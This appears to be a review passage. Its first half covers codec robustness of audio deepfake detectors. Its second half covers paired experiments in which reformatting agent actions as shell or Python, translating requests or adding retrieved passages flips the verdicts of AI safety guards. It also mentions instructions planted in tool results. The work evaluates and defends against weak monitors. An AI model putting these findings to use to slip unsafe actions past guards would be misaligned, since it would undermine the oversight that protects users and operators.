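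Training on codec-processed audio helped much less with the unfamiliar sources in the deepfake task. Chen and colleagues prepared their deepfake entry in a similar way, using MP3, AAC (the usual codec in M4A files) and simulated recording devices. Its EER was 20.33%, compared with 5.46% for their entry in the telephone task. The deepfake entry's EER was 22.04% on the uncompressed files alone, so better preparation for codecs could not have solved the problem. Cohen and colleagues reached 15.46% with their best single system, close to the challenge winner's 15.64%.

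### Noise that imitates no codec

RawBoost distorts the waveform without any knowledge of the codec. Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, combined three distortions, each with random settings:

1. Filters weaken several frequency bands and add harmonics, as an overloaded amplifier does.
2. Impulses change up to 10% of the samples, by amounts that depend on how loud each sample is.
3. Steady background noise, stronger at some frequencies than at others, covers the whole recording.

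The researchers applied RawBoost's distortions to the training data of RawNet2, the challenge baseline that works directly on the waveform. Using the first two distortions in sequence lowered its EER on the telephone task from 9.50% to 5.31%. Another team's RawNet2, trained on copies of the audio passed through codecs, had an EER of 6.36%. Generic distortion worked about as well as simulating codecs, even though the detector had not been trained on any of the codecs in the test. The researchers compared several combinations on the test data, which favours the best one, but even the worst RawBoost result they list (7.85%) beats the baseline. The kind of distortion matters, because additive noise from a different tool, WavAugment, raised the EER to 13.38%.

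Neural codecs are a harder test. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, ran published detectors on the 2019 test set after compressing it in different ways:

| Detector | Original | MP3, AAC or Opus at 12 kbit/s | Average of seven neural codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | 3.81% | 4.42% | 9.28% |
| AASIST | 0.83% | 13.13% | 7.54% |

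Strong conventional compression hardly affected the detector trained with RawBoost, but neural codecs raised its EER by 5.5 percentage points, close to the 6.7-point rise for AASIST. The two networks differ in design, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Phase perturbation

A sound has a magnitude (strength) and a phase (timing) at each frequency. People notice changes in magnitude more than changes in phase, so many codecs preserve magnitude and let phase change. Zang, Zhang and Duan suspected that detectors working on the waveform rely on phase (*Phase perturbation improves channel robustness for speech spoofing countermeasures*, 2023). When they fully randomised the phase of the 2019 test recordings, AASIST's EER rose from 1.35% to 56.91%.

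To reduce this reliance, they split each training recording into magnitude and phase, shifted every phase value by a random amount within a set limit, and rebuilt the waveform. They then tested AASIST on the telephone task, averaging over three training runs:

| Largest phase shift in training | No codec | A-law | Public telephone network | Opus | All conditions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
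| None | 4.68% | 5.87% | 14.39% | 10.26% | 9.91% |
| 45 degrees | 4.49% | 6.18% | 8.68% | 8.20% | 7.33% |
| 90 degrees | 6.72% | 7.00% | 7.34% | 7.30% | 7.31% |

The improvement came without any codec in training. It was largest on the public network and absent for A-law, which encodes the waveform itself and so keeps much of the phase. The larger shift made the error rates nearly equal, but partly by making clean speech harder to classify, since phase contains useful evidence. The smaller shift gave almost the same pooled result without that drawback. As a control, Zang and colleagues disturbed the magnitudes instead, and even the mildest setting raised the pooled EER to 14.54%. They did not test the method on speech from other corpora.

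### The wav2vec 2.0 experiment

A pretrained front end is a speech model, such as WavLM, that replaces the first stage of a detector. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) used XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 with about 300 million parameters. During pretraining, the model learns to pick the correct content for hidden parts of a recording from several alternatives. This needs no labels, and XLS-R's pretraining data contained only genuine speech, in 128 languages.

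The researchers connected XLS-R to an AASIST classifier and trained both together on the clean 2019 data. For comparison, they trained AASIST with its usual first stage, a set of filters. They also trained both versions with RawBoost, using filtering and impulses for the telephone task and steady noise for the deepfake task. The table gives average EERs over three training runs, for the versions with an extra attention layer that the researchers added:

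| Training data | Telephone, filters | Telephone, XLS-R | Deepfake, filters | Deepfake, XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 11.61% | 6.15% | 25.08% | 7.70% |
| With RawBoost for that task | 7.87% | 1.00% | 25.38% | 3.69% |

The best single runs reached 0.82% on the telephone task and 2.85% on the deepfake task, where the best challenge entry had reached 15.64%.

On the deepfake task, most of the improvement came from the pretrained model, XLS-R, which lowered the equal error rate (EER) by 17 percentage points without augmentation. RawBoost augmentation had no effect on the version with filters. On the telephone task, RawBoost helped more when combined with XLS-R, reducing the EER by more than four fifths, compared with about a third with the filters.

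In its best run on clean training data, XLS-R had an EER of 0.26% without a codec, but 7.84% over the public telephone network and 4.97% over GSM. With RawBoost, the EER did not exceed 1% in any condition. The added noise also seems to have aligned the scores across codecs. Before augmentation, the pooled EER was 4.48%, well above the 2.7% average of the separate EERs for the seven conditions. Afterwards, the pooled EER was 0.8% and the average was 0.6%.

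The deepfake result depends on a fortunate choice of steady noise, which Tak and colleagues describe as optimised for that database. With the telephone version of RawBoost instead, the average EER was 7.32%, hardly better than with no augmentation, and the best run was worse (6.64% against 4.57%). A developer who doesn't know what a detector will face can't choose the noise to match. But the steady noise also lowered the best run's EER on uncompressed files, from 4.58% to 2.34%, so it evidently helped with unfamiliar sources as well as compression.

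The detector had not been trained on labelled data from either task, so this combination passes the test better than any earlier repair. However, as Tak and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with the challenge entries is not like-for-like, because XLS-R was trained on speech from outside the challenge. That speech included BABEL, a collection of telephone conversations, so the model had already been exposed to telephone sound.

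The advantage also did not extend to every later test. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the Speech DF Arena leaderboard results, where the 2022 system has an EER of 11.2% on In-the-Wild and 16.2% on ASVspoof 5. The leaderboard apparently uses the telephone version, since it lists 6.63% for the deepfake task.

### Fusion

Fusion combines the scores of several detectors, usually by averaging them, so that errors made by only one detector count for less. Cohen and colleagues averaged their two best deepfake detectors, which lowered the EER from 15.46% to 14.46%. On the telephone task, a weighted average of seven detectors had an EER of 4.66%, compared with 5.18% for the best single detector. Fusion gave a small gain on unfamiliar sources but did not eliminate the errors, presumably because detectors trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues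 also found a clear benefit, but they measured it only on development data that they had processed with simulated codecs.

Wang and colleagues note that ensembles were still common among the better entries to ASVspoof 5. *Component-Level Ensemble Fusion for Speech and Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that RawBoost improved some networks but not others, which is a practical reason to use ensembles. Its search for the best ensemble therefore included versions of the networks trained with and without RawBoost.

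### ASVspoof 5: the hardest codec was not the best lesson

On ASVspoof 5, Lopez and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding Encodec to training, but much more from generic noise. Their detector also builds on XLS-R, and these are its results after training on the challenge's own data:

| Augmentation | EER on the ASVspoof 5 test |
|---|---|
| None | 7.68% |
| Encodec | 7.58% |
| White noise, room echo and RawBoost | 3.57% |
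| The same, plus resampling to 8,000 hertz and back | 4.98% |

Noise, echo and RawBoost together halved the error without imitating any of the test's codecs. Adding resampling made the result worse, though it was still better than with Encodec alone. Lopez and colleagues think resampling was redundant because their detector already filtered out high frequencies. The experiment doesn't show which of the other three distortions mattered most.

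These gains were measured on new codecs but not on new sources of speech. The organisers took both the training and test recordings from Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks that was also in XLS-R's pretraining data. When Lopez and colleagues trained on 2019 data instead, RawBoost lowered the EER on In-the-Wild from 5.78% to 4.29% but raised it on a sample of ASVspoof 5 from 10.90% to 11.87%.

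*XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports no improvement from adding a randomly compressed copy of every training recording, and no substantial improvement from RawBoost. The team suspects that the training data already contained compressed speech.

Pretrained models made a larger difference in the challenge, although this comparison isn't like-for-like either. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports an EER of 2.59% for the best open entry, which used pretrained representations, and 14.33% for the same team's closed entry, which used handcrafted features.

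### What current systems use

Leading detectors now combine a large pretrained model with varied training data and many kinds of augmentation. Teffic-Audio, which had the lowest pooled EER on Speech DF Arena in July 2026, starts from a pretrained model called w2v-BERT 2.0. Farhadipour and colleagues use the same model. Lin and colleagues trained Teffic-Audio on 19 datasets and compared three versions that differ only in augmentation:

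| Augmentation | All 14 test sets pooled | 2021 telephone | 2021 deepfake | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.44% | 7.97% | 1.30% | 13.63% | 1.24% |
| RawBoost | 5.90% | 4.55% | 0.35% | 17.81% | 1.19% |
| Full mix | 1.45% | 2.04% | 0.26% | 1.41% | 1.32% |

The full mix combines RawBoost with room echo, background noise, music, pitch shifts, filtering, lost packets and nine codecs. Its largest gain is on ASVspoof 5, but the nine codecs include all of that test's codecs except AMR, even Encodec, so the gain is mostly on transformations seen in training. On In-the-Wild, which was not in the training data, augmentation made almost no difference. The varied training data had already reduced the error to about 1%.

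Lin and colleagues also trained other networks with the full mix and the same labelled data. The pooled EER was 15.7% for AASIST, which has no pretraining, and 6.1% for a detector built on the pretrained XLS-R. This is fairer evidence for pretrained models than the challenge results because the detectors shared the same labelled data. However, the pretrained models are also far larger.

RawBoost is still used on its own. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) treats RawBoost copies as additional training domains, and includes a control with augmentation alone to separate RawBoost's effect from that of its new training method. *GLAD* (2026) argues that blind augmentation can't guarantee robustness, because traces of the channel and of synthesis are mixed in the recording.

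Abdullah and colleagues tried to separate these traces with a training objective that penalises a detector for representing a recording and its compressed copy differently:

loss = classification error + 0.7 · (average difference between the two representations)

Researchers trained detectors based on XLS-R on 2019 data with one neural codec at a time, then tested them on seven. In tests on the In-the-Wild dataset, both the recordings and six of the codecs were new to each detector. Training with BigCodec lowered the average equal error rate (EER) on the six codecs not used in training from 23.5% to 19.5%, but training with WavTokenizer raised it from 20.2% to 23.2% and raised the EER on uncompressed recordings from 8.3% to 21.9%.

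Training with all seven codecs did not solve the problem. It cut the average EER under neural compression from 41.9% to 9.8% on FoR, another collection of real and fake speech, but left it at about 23% on In-the-Wild. The EER on uncompressed In-the-Wild recordings also more than doubled, to 18.0%. Because the baseline was trained without compressed copies, the experiment doesn't show whether the extra penalty works better than ordinary codec augmentation.

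The detectors that Abdullah and colleagues found most fragile were trained on resynthesised speech labelled as fake. One of them, with two billion parameters, had an EER of 1.0% on the original FoR recordings and 51.2% on average after neural compression. Teffic-Audio's training data includes 634,926 fakes of this kind. Its augmentation also passes some genuine speech through Encodec and keeps the genuine label, but Teffic-Audio may still have the same weakness with other neural codecs. That weakness would improve its score on CodecFake, one of the leaderboard's test sets, because CodecFake counts resynthesised speech as fake.

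## Paired experiments on agent guards: the same action written as JSON, code or shell

ASVspoof 2021 compared groups of recordings that had gone through different telephone lines. Agent guards allow a stricter test, because researchers can write one tool call in several forms and run the same guard on every version. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, October 2026) did this and, with each tool call as its own control, could count individual verdicts that changed.

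### Changing only the proposed action

The steps come from TS-Bench, the collection of agent runs that Mou and colleagues built to train and test TS-Guard. Each proposed action opens with the agent's rationale, a sentence or two on why it is taking this step, followed by a tool name and arguments in JSON. Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept the user's request, the history of earlier steps and the label identical and rewrote only the action. A hotel booking would look like this:

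```
Rationale   The user chose the Riverside, so I will book it.

JSON        tool:  reserve_hotel
            input: {"hotel": "Riverside"}

Python      tool:  execute_python
            input: {"code": "reserve_hotel(hotel='Riverside')"}

Shell       tool:  execute_bash
            input: {"command": "reserve-hotel --hotel Riverside"}

Prose       I will now book a room at the Riverside.
```

The rationale stays in place in all four. A fifth version keeps the JSON call and drops the rationale.

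A program writes the Python and shell forms, and a parser converts each one back. A step is included only if the recovered tool name and arguments match the original exactly. All 6,764 steps with readable JSON arguments passed. Each step can therefore keep its original label without being judged again, and lost evidence can't explain a changed verdict.

Besides the trailing space, Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a second placebo, which leaves the action unchanged but adds the general-purpose Python tool to the list of available tools. They included it because a guard might react to the longer list rather than to the rewritten action. The longer list alone raised Llama 4 Maverick's recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 percentage points. The researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling whole agent runs, because steps from one run resemble each other, and they fixed the analysis before running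 any guard on a rewritten action.

The main results cover 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, where the danger comes from instructions planted in tool results, and 718 from AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful. The paper's eleven guards include a second run of Gemini 3.8 Flash without the user's request. Five are specialised guards, which ran with their developers' prompts. The general-purpose models all received the assessment prompt that Mou and colleagues wrote for TS-Bench.

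### Results for the shell form

The table shows the percentage-point change in each guard's error rates when shell commands replaced JSON calls. Flips are reported after subtracting those from the matching placebo.

| Guard | AgentDojo: false positives with JSON | AgentDojo: change in false positives | AgentDojo: change in recall | AgentDojo: flips | AgentHarm: change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
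| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 | 43.1 | +17.0 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 | 18.8 | +10.7 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 | 22.5 | +12.1 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 | 15.6 | +12.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 | 0.6 | +1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +1.5 | +1.7 | 2.6 | +1.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +1.2 | +0.6 | 1.8 | −5.8 |
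| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The format made little difference to the verdicts of Gemini and Claude, the two models that the paper classes as frontier guards. Gemini gave the same verdict on all 1,220 AgentDojo steps in JSON, Python and shell. Neither model's error rates changed by more than 3.4 percentage points in any form on either set of steps. The largest change was Gemini's on AgentHarm, where it newly blocked eight of the 206 benign steps and allowed one it had blocked before.

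Four of the five specialised guards became much stricter when actions were written as shell commands. TS-Guard blocked 29% of the benign AgentDojo steps, Safiron about 63%, ShieldAgent 67% and AgentDoG 93%, so any of them would repeatedly interrupt an agent doing ordinary work.

Stability is separate from accuracy. Qwen's verdicts hardly depend on the form of the action, but it blocks about a third of the benign AgentDojo steps in every form. Nemotron, the least accurate general-purpose model on AgentHarm, did slightly better there when actions were written as shell commands, because it blocked fewer benign steps and caught as many unsafe ones. Llama changed 83 of its 1,220 AgentDojo verdicts, but its false positives rose by only 13 because it newly blocked 36 benign steps and newly allowed 23. The placebo alone would be expected to produce about 50 of those 83 changes.

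Python had a weaker effect than shell. It raised false positives on AgentDojo by 5.1 points for Safiron, 5.3 for TS-Guard, 13.4 for ShieldAgent and 18.7 for AgentDoG. Python and shell both place the call inside a general-purpose tool, so this wrapping can't account for the whole shell effect. But the second placebo declares only the Python tool, so some of the shell effect might come from just having a shell in the tool list. A placebo that declared the shell tool without using it would show whether it does.

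Three of the four large shifts come from guards built for a different task than judging whether the next step is safe. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a guard that decides whether an agent behaved unsafely at any point in a run, and ShieldAgent and Safiron were built to judge whole runs or plans. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to connect all three through adapters, and the guards' balanced accuracy on AgentDojo was only 0.57 to 0.76 before any rewriting. The shifts are good evidence of instability but provide little evidence of how well these guards do their intended job.

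Of the two remaining guards, both made for single steps, only TS-Guard's results changed with the action's format. StepGuard was trained on examples that pair one context with different actions, which may have helped, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that five guards are too few to identify which property protects one of them. Greater size doesn't explain StepGuard's stability, since it has 4 billion parameters and TS-Guard has 7.6 billion.

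The rewritten actions are also simpler than real agent code. Each form has a single style, in which one command calls one tool with all its arguments written out, and nobody ran any of the commands. A coding agent may use variables, loops and several calls in one script. The regular style lets a short parser restore the JSON call, and with it the guard's original verdict. It may also make the stable guards look more robust than they are, since Gemini's verdicts never flipped on one-line commands but might on a fifty-line script.

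### Caution or lost discrimination?

TS-Guard's results can be converted to counts. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran it on the original JSON steps, its errors differed by a few steps from those Mou and colleagues reported.

| TS-Guard on AgentDojo | JSON | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps blocked, of 352 | 311 (88.4%) | 334 (94.9%) |
| Benign steps blocked, of 868 | 68 (7.8%) | 252 (29.0%) |
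| Balanced accuracy | 0.903 | 0.829 |
| Share of blocked steps that are unsafe | 82% | 57% |

Writing the actions as shell commands made TS-Guard block 196 benign steps it had allowed before and allow 12 it had blocked. TS-Guard also caught 26 unsafe steps it had missed before, but missed 3 it had caught.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger interpret this to mean that TS-Guard has become worse at telling safe steps from unsafe ones, not just quicker to block. The rise in recall doesn't prove this, because a lower threshold would also raise both rates. The fall in balanced accuracy is better evidence, though lowering the threshold too far would also reduce it.

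A rough calculation separates the effect of greater caution from that of lost discrimination. If scores are again assumed to be normally distributed with equal spread for safe and unsafe steps, TS-Guard's JSON error rates imply that the two means are 2.6 standard deviations apart. A guard with that separation could reach 94.9% recall through caution alone, but would block 16.5% of benign steps. TS-Guard blocked 29.0% at the same recall, which implies a separation of 2.2. On this model, caution explains about two fifths of the added false positives and lost discrimination explains the rest. The split is approximate because TS-Guard returns one of three ratings instead of a score, so its actual trade-off between false positives and missed unsafe steps can't be traced.

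The case is stronger on ASB, a third set of agent runs, with 4,826 usable steps. There the shell form raised TS-Guard's false-positive rate by 37.8 points and its recall, which was already 97%, by only 1.5. A guard that still separated the classes well could have gained that much recall with far fewer added false positives. ASB is also the benchmark closest to TS-Guard's training, since Mou and colleagues trained the guard on three of ASB's ten domains and tested it on the other seven. Training on similar content evidently did not prevent these errors when the actions were written in an unfamiliar form.

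The action format also affects how guards rank against each other. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard fell from fifth to last of eight guards when the actions were written as shell commands. A developer who chose a guard by its JSON results could therefore pick the wrong one for a coding agent.

### Prose, and actions without a rationale

Rewriting the actions in plain English had little effect on TS-Guard. It flipped 2.2% of the guard's AgentDojo verdicts beyond the placebo, and the changes were mostly improvements, with recall rising by 4.3 points and the false-positive rate staying the same. All the guards that could take prose as input stayed within 3 points of the placebo. If TS-Guard were reacting to any format other than JSON, prose should have changed its verdicts too, so general unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause of the shell effect. The cause is more likely something in the commands themselves,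 such as a learned association between shell syntax and danger.

The prose versions are less certain to be equivalent than the code versions, because Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the sentences. Demirkiran and Ernstberger required each sentence to contain every argument value and to add no words of urgency or permission. Another Gemini model then recovered the exact tool and arguments from 1,745 of 1,921 sentences, and most of the failures were minor, such as a full stop included in a value. Four of the specialised guards, including StepGuard, gave no verdict on prose because their software accepts only a tool name and arguments. StepGuard's stability therefore extends only to actions that arrive as tool calls.

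Removing the rationale changed the verdicts of more general-purpose models than writing the action as shell did. On AgentDojo, the false-positive rate rose by 3.6 points for Llama, 5.0 for Nemotron and 11.9 for AgentDoG. Claude's fell by 3.2 points, with no clear change in recall. Demirkiran and Ernstberger explain that the rationale in these steps often repeats the planted instruction, so suspicious text accompanies a harmless action. StepGuard's verdicts changed no more than they did under the placebo.

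One experiment tested what guards use the rationale for by running Gemini with and without access to the user's request. On AgentHarm, hiding the request lowered Gemini's recall from 83% to 76%. Removing the rationale as well lowered it by another 4.4 points (confidence interval 0.9 to 8.4). When Gemini could see the request, removing the rationale did not lower its recall.

The paper concludes that guards infer intent from the rationale. For Gemini, the results support a narrower claim, that it uses the rationale to infer intent when the request is missing. The control covers one model, and the extra loss comes from 11 newly missed steps, partly offset by others that Gemini newly caught. The narrower claim can't explain why AgentDoG blocks more without a rationale, since AgentDoG had the request throughout.

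Even the narrower claim matters for subagents, whose guard may not have access to the user's original request. Such a guard would have to infer intent from text written by the agent it is checking. A developer might also shorten or hide that text for ordinary reasons, such as cost, which could change the guard's verdicts even though the agent's actions stay the same.

### Skill with structured data

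An earlier benchmark, *TraceSafe*, suggested that guards struggle with the format of tool calls. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 agent runs. They took runs in which an agent had correctly completed a harmless task and used a program to insert one fault into each. The 12 kinds of fault include a planted instruction in a tool's output, a secret key passed to a weather tool, and a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

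Chen and colleagues then compared the models' TraceSafe results with their results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 with a test of finding unsupported claims in text based on structured data, 0.63 with a coding test, and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. They conclude that the main bottleneck is reading structured data, not safety training.

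This correlation is weaker evidence than a paired change, because models that read JSON well differ from the others in many other ways that could produce it, including training data and general ability. ToolRosetta keeps the guard the same and changes only the form of the action, so differences between models can't explain a flip in its verdict.

The choice of tests probably also contributes. Seven of TraceSafe's 12 faults concern tool definitions or arguments, such as a missing data type, so the benchmark partly measures the ability to read structured data. The jailbreak test measures whether a model refuses a request, which is a different skill from noticing a fault in an agent's work. The sample is also small. If the correlations cover the 13 general-purpose models, the 95% interval is about 0.42 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.79, and about −0.52 to 0.59 for the correlation of 0.05.

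TraceSafe tested two prompts on the same model, Qwen3-14B. When asked only whether a run was safe, the model recognised just 14.5% of the benign runs. When it had to choose between "benign" and four kinds of risk, it recognised 84.0% of them and still caught about as many unsafe runs (83%, compared with 82%). A general-purpose model's false positive rate therefore depends heavily on how the developer phrases the question and what answers it allows. ToolRosetta used one prompt for all such models, so their stability under that prompt may not carry over to others.

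The two studies are also less consistent on specialised guards than their summaries suggest. Chen and colleagues state that general-purpose models consistently did better. But in their safe-or-unsafe test without risk definitions, five of the six specialised guards had a higher balanced accuracy than every general-purpose model except gpt-oss-120b, though no guard reached 60%. The specialised guards mostly missed faults, while the general-purpose models mostly flagged everything.

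Comparing a guard's results across benchmarks, like a correlation, can't isolate the effect of format, because other things differ too. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report that PolicyGuard-4B, a guard trained to find policy violations, has an F1 score of 87.6 on its own benchmark and 7.1 on ATBench, a set of long agent runs. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum here is 100.) They attribute such collapses to the change of interface. But ATBench also has different tasks and harms, and PolicyGuard might have missed those harms in its usual format too.

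### Harmless documents around a message

Benign changes can also add text around a message without altering it. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the user's question. A guard that checks the full prompt then has to judge a short question inside several pages of text.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured how adding Wikipedia passages to a question affected the verdicts of three versions of Llama Guard and of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which they prompted to act as guards. They added five passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions from existing benchmarks, and to each of 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous, then compared the verdicts with and without the passages. They also had eight language models answer the harmful questions, and compared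 the guards' verdicts on the same answer when the question came with the passages and when it didn't.

| What the guard judged | Average share of verdicts that flipped | Share of flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 10.9% | 72% |
| Harmless questions | about 14% | 33% |
| Answers to harmful questions | 8.4% | 64% (of 150 checked by hand) |

In the first two rows, about 70% of the flips went from unsafe to safe, which is wrong for a harmful question and right for a harmless one. Encyclopedia text seems to make a guard more likely to judge whatever accompanies it safe, whereas shell syntax had the opposite effect. Llama Guard 4 was affected most, with 24% of its verdicts on harmful questions flipping, nine tenths of them to the wrong answer.

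Adding a single passage caused most of the flips, and using up to ten made only a modest difference for most guards, so length was not the main cause. Passages picked at random from Wikipedia also flipped verdicts, sometimes more often than relevant ones. When She and colleagues told the guards to ignore retrieved documents, flips on questions fell for three of the five guards, but for four of the five a larger share of the remaining flips was wrong. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers.

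The study has no placebo condition. The passages arrived inside a standard template with its own wording, and an empty template would have shown how much of the effect came from that wording. Noise is also a concern for gpt-oss-120b, whose verdicts varied so much in ToolRosetta that Demirkiran and Ernstberger reported only its noise level. Neither the template nor noise is likely to explain a consistent drift towards "safe", since noise alone would not be expected to favour one direction so strongly in both sets of questions.

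Ten passages are still short compared with the log of a long agent run. *LongGuard* (2026) extends the test to 32,000 tokens by hiding an unsafe passage in a long text. It compares two versions of the text, one padded with harmless filler and one that repeats the unsafe passage. If a guard misses the passage only in the filler version, the cause is dilution rather than length. TraceSafe found that accuracy did not fall in longer runs and improved somewhat in runs of 15 or more steps. But it did not pair long runs with shorter versions of the same runs, and its long runs differ from its short ones in more than length.

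Tool results that contain an attack can instead make a guard block too much. GPT-4o caught every unsafe AgentDojo step in Mou and colleagues' tests, but its accuracy of 55.7% means that it also blocked about 62% of the benign ones. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the instructions planted in the history, which they say lead many guards to flag whatever the agent does next as unsafe, even if it ignores the attack and continues the user's task. They did not rerun the guards without these instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

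A guard can't solve these problems by ignoring context, because the same payment may be safe after one request and theft after another. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges. The judges could use new information in the prompt, but they rarely changed a verdict when that information, or the definition of safety they were given, conflicted with their priors. Some of the stability that counts in a guard's favour on paired tests may therefore be a failure to respond to relevant context, which only test items whose correct label changes with the context can reveal.

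## Paired experiments on guards: paraphrase and translation

A step-level guard reads the user's request as well as the proposed action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger released LinguaGuardBench in October 2026, the same month as ToolRosetta. The benchmark keeps the action fixed and changes only the wording or language of the request. It uses the same 1,220 AgentDojo steps, which come from 589 agent runs but only 58 different requests.

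Gemini 3.8 Flash translated each request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, which range from languages with plenty of digital text to languages with little. The researchers also produced six English rewordings: one with typing errors, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one long and polite, one casual, and one that a person wrote before seeing any of the machine versions. The placebo added a space at the end and removed doubled spaces.

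Everything else the guard reads stays in English, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. LinguaGuardBench therefore tests translation of only the guard's trusted input. It can't show how a guard would judge an agent that works in Turkish, or whether the guard would detect an instruction planted in a Turkish email.

Two other language models compared each version with the original, and a person read all the English, German, French and Turkish ones. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic. Four Amharic requests were repaired after the models flagged problems, including one that had turned "both lunch and dinner" into "lunch or dinner".

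### Small effects of rewording, larger effects of translation

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards, four of them built specifically for agents. The table shows 12 of the 19. The rewording and translation columns give the flip rate in excess of the placebo's, in percentage points, averaged over all versions. The last two columns give the largest change in error rates under any one translation.

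| Guard | Flips with placebo | Added by rewording | Added by translation | Largest change in false positives | Largest change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.5 (Turkish) | −0.4 (Turkish) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.8 (German) | +1.8 (Turkish) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 4.2% | 0.5 | 2.2 | +5.0 (Amharic) | +1.7 (Amharic) |
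| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 (German) | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.0% | 0.4 | 0.6 | +2.8 (Amharic) | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1.2% | 0.5 | 1.8 | −1.4 (Amharic) | −7.4 (Amharic) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8% | 1.4 | 3.9 | +2.5 (Swahili) | −2.0 (German) |
| TS-Guard, 7.6B | 4.5% | 1.4 | 3.4 | +3.6 (German) | −3.1 (Turkish) |
| Safiron, 8B | 0.4% | 1.3 | 2.9 | −0.6 (Amharic) | −3.4 (Turkish) |
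| AgentDoG, 4B | 2.4% | 1.8 | 4.3 | +1.5 (Amharic) | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent, 7B | 1.6% | 3.5 | 7.7 | −7.6 (German) | +2.3 (French) |

On average, rewording added at most 1.4 points to the flip rate of any general-purpose guard, but a single style could matter more. The long, polite version lowered the false-positive rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points and raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B, another small model, by 3.0 points.

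Translation had a larger effect than paraphrase, especially on the purpose-built guards, and the effect grew as the language became rarer. Across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, including the four purpose-built ones, translation raised the flip rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Amharic is also the only one of the five not written in Latin script, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of script.

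No error rate for the three frontier guards (Gemini, Claude and GLM 5.2) changed by more than 1.1 points. But the result for Swahili and Amharic comes from Gemini alone, because the researchers ran Claude and GLM only on the other three languages.

Translation changed more of ShieldAgent's verdicts than any other guard's, but most of the changes were improvements. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of benign steps in English and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in every other language, while its recall changed little.

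### Which guards miss more attacks

Demirkiran and Ernstberger report that the effect of translation tended to vary with model size. Open models of 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more benign steps after translation, while every clear loss of recall was in a guard below 10 billion. They call this a tendency because some small guards, such as TS-Guard, also blocked more benign steps.

A guard's recall in English predicts these losses at least as well as its size. The guards that clearly lost recall had caught between 41% and 86% of the unsafe steps in English. None of the guards that had caught more than 90% lost a meaningful amount, including Qwen 3.5 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. A guard that already misses many unsafe steps probably has many others close to its threshold, where a small disturbance can let them through. The evidence is only suggestive with so few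 guards, but a developer can check English recall without any translated data.

The changes also cluster in a few requests. One asks for the highest-rated hotel in Paris and says what to do if there are several. TS-Guard blocked 12% of this request's 26 steps in English and 92% in Turkish. A user making this request in Turkish would have almost every step blocked, even if the average block rate across requests changed by only a few points. This request accounts for nearly a fifth of all the verdicts that the Turkish translation changed. For another request, TS-Guard's block rate fell from 92% in English to 33% in Swahili.

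This clustering makes the averages less certain than they look. The researchers again computed confidence intervals by resampling runs, not requests, and acknowledge the intervals are probably too narrow.

### The guard that never saw the request

Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable because it did not need the user's request. When the researchers removed the request from its input and reran it on the original steps, it gave the same verdict all 3,660 times (1,220 steps, three runs each). Its stability is therefore no evidence that it understands Turkish or Amharic requests well. A strong model can evidently recognise an unsafe AgentDojo step from the tool results and the agent's reasoning alone.

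The language of the request could matter more on other tasks, such as those in AgentHarm, where Gemini caught fewer unsafe steps without the request. LinguaGuardBench contains no AgentHarm steps, so it doesn't test this.

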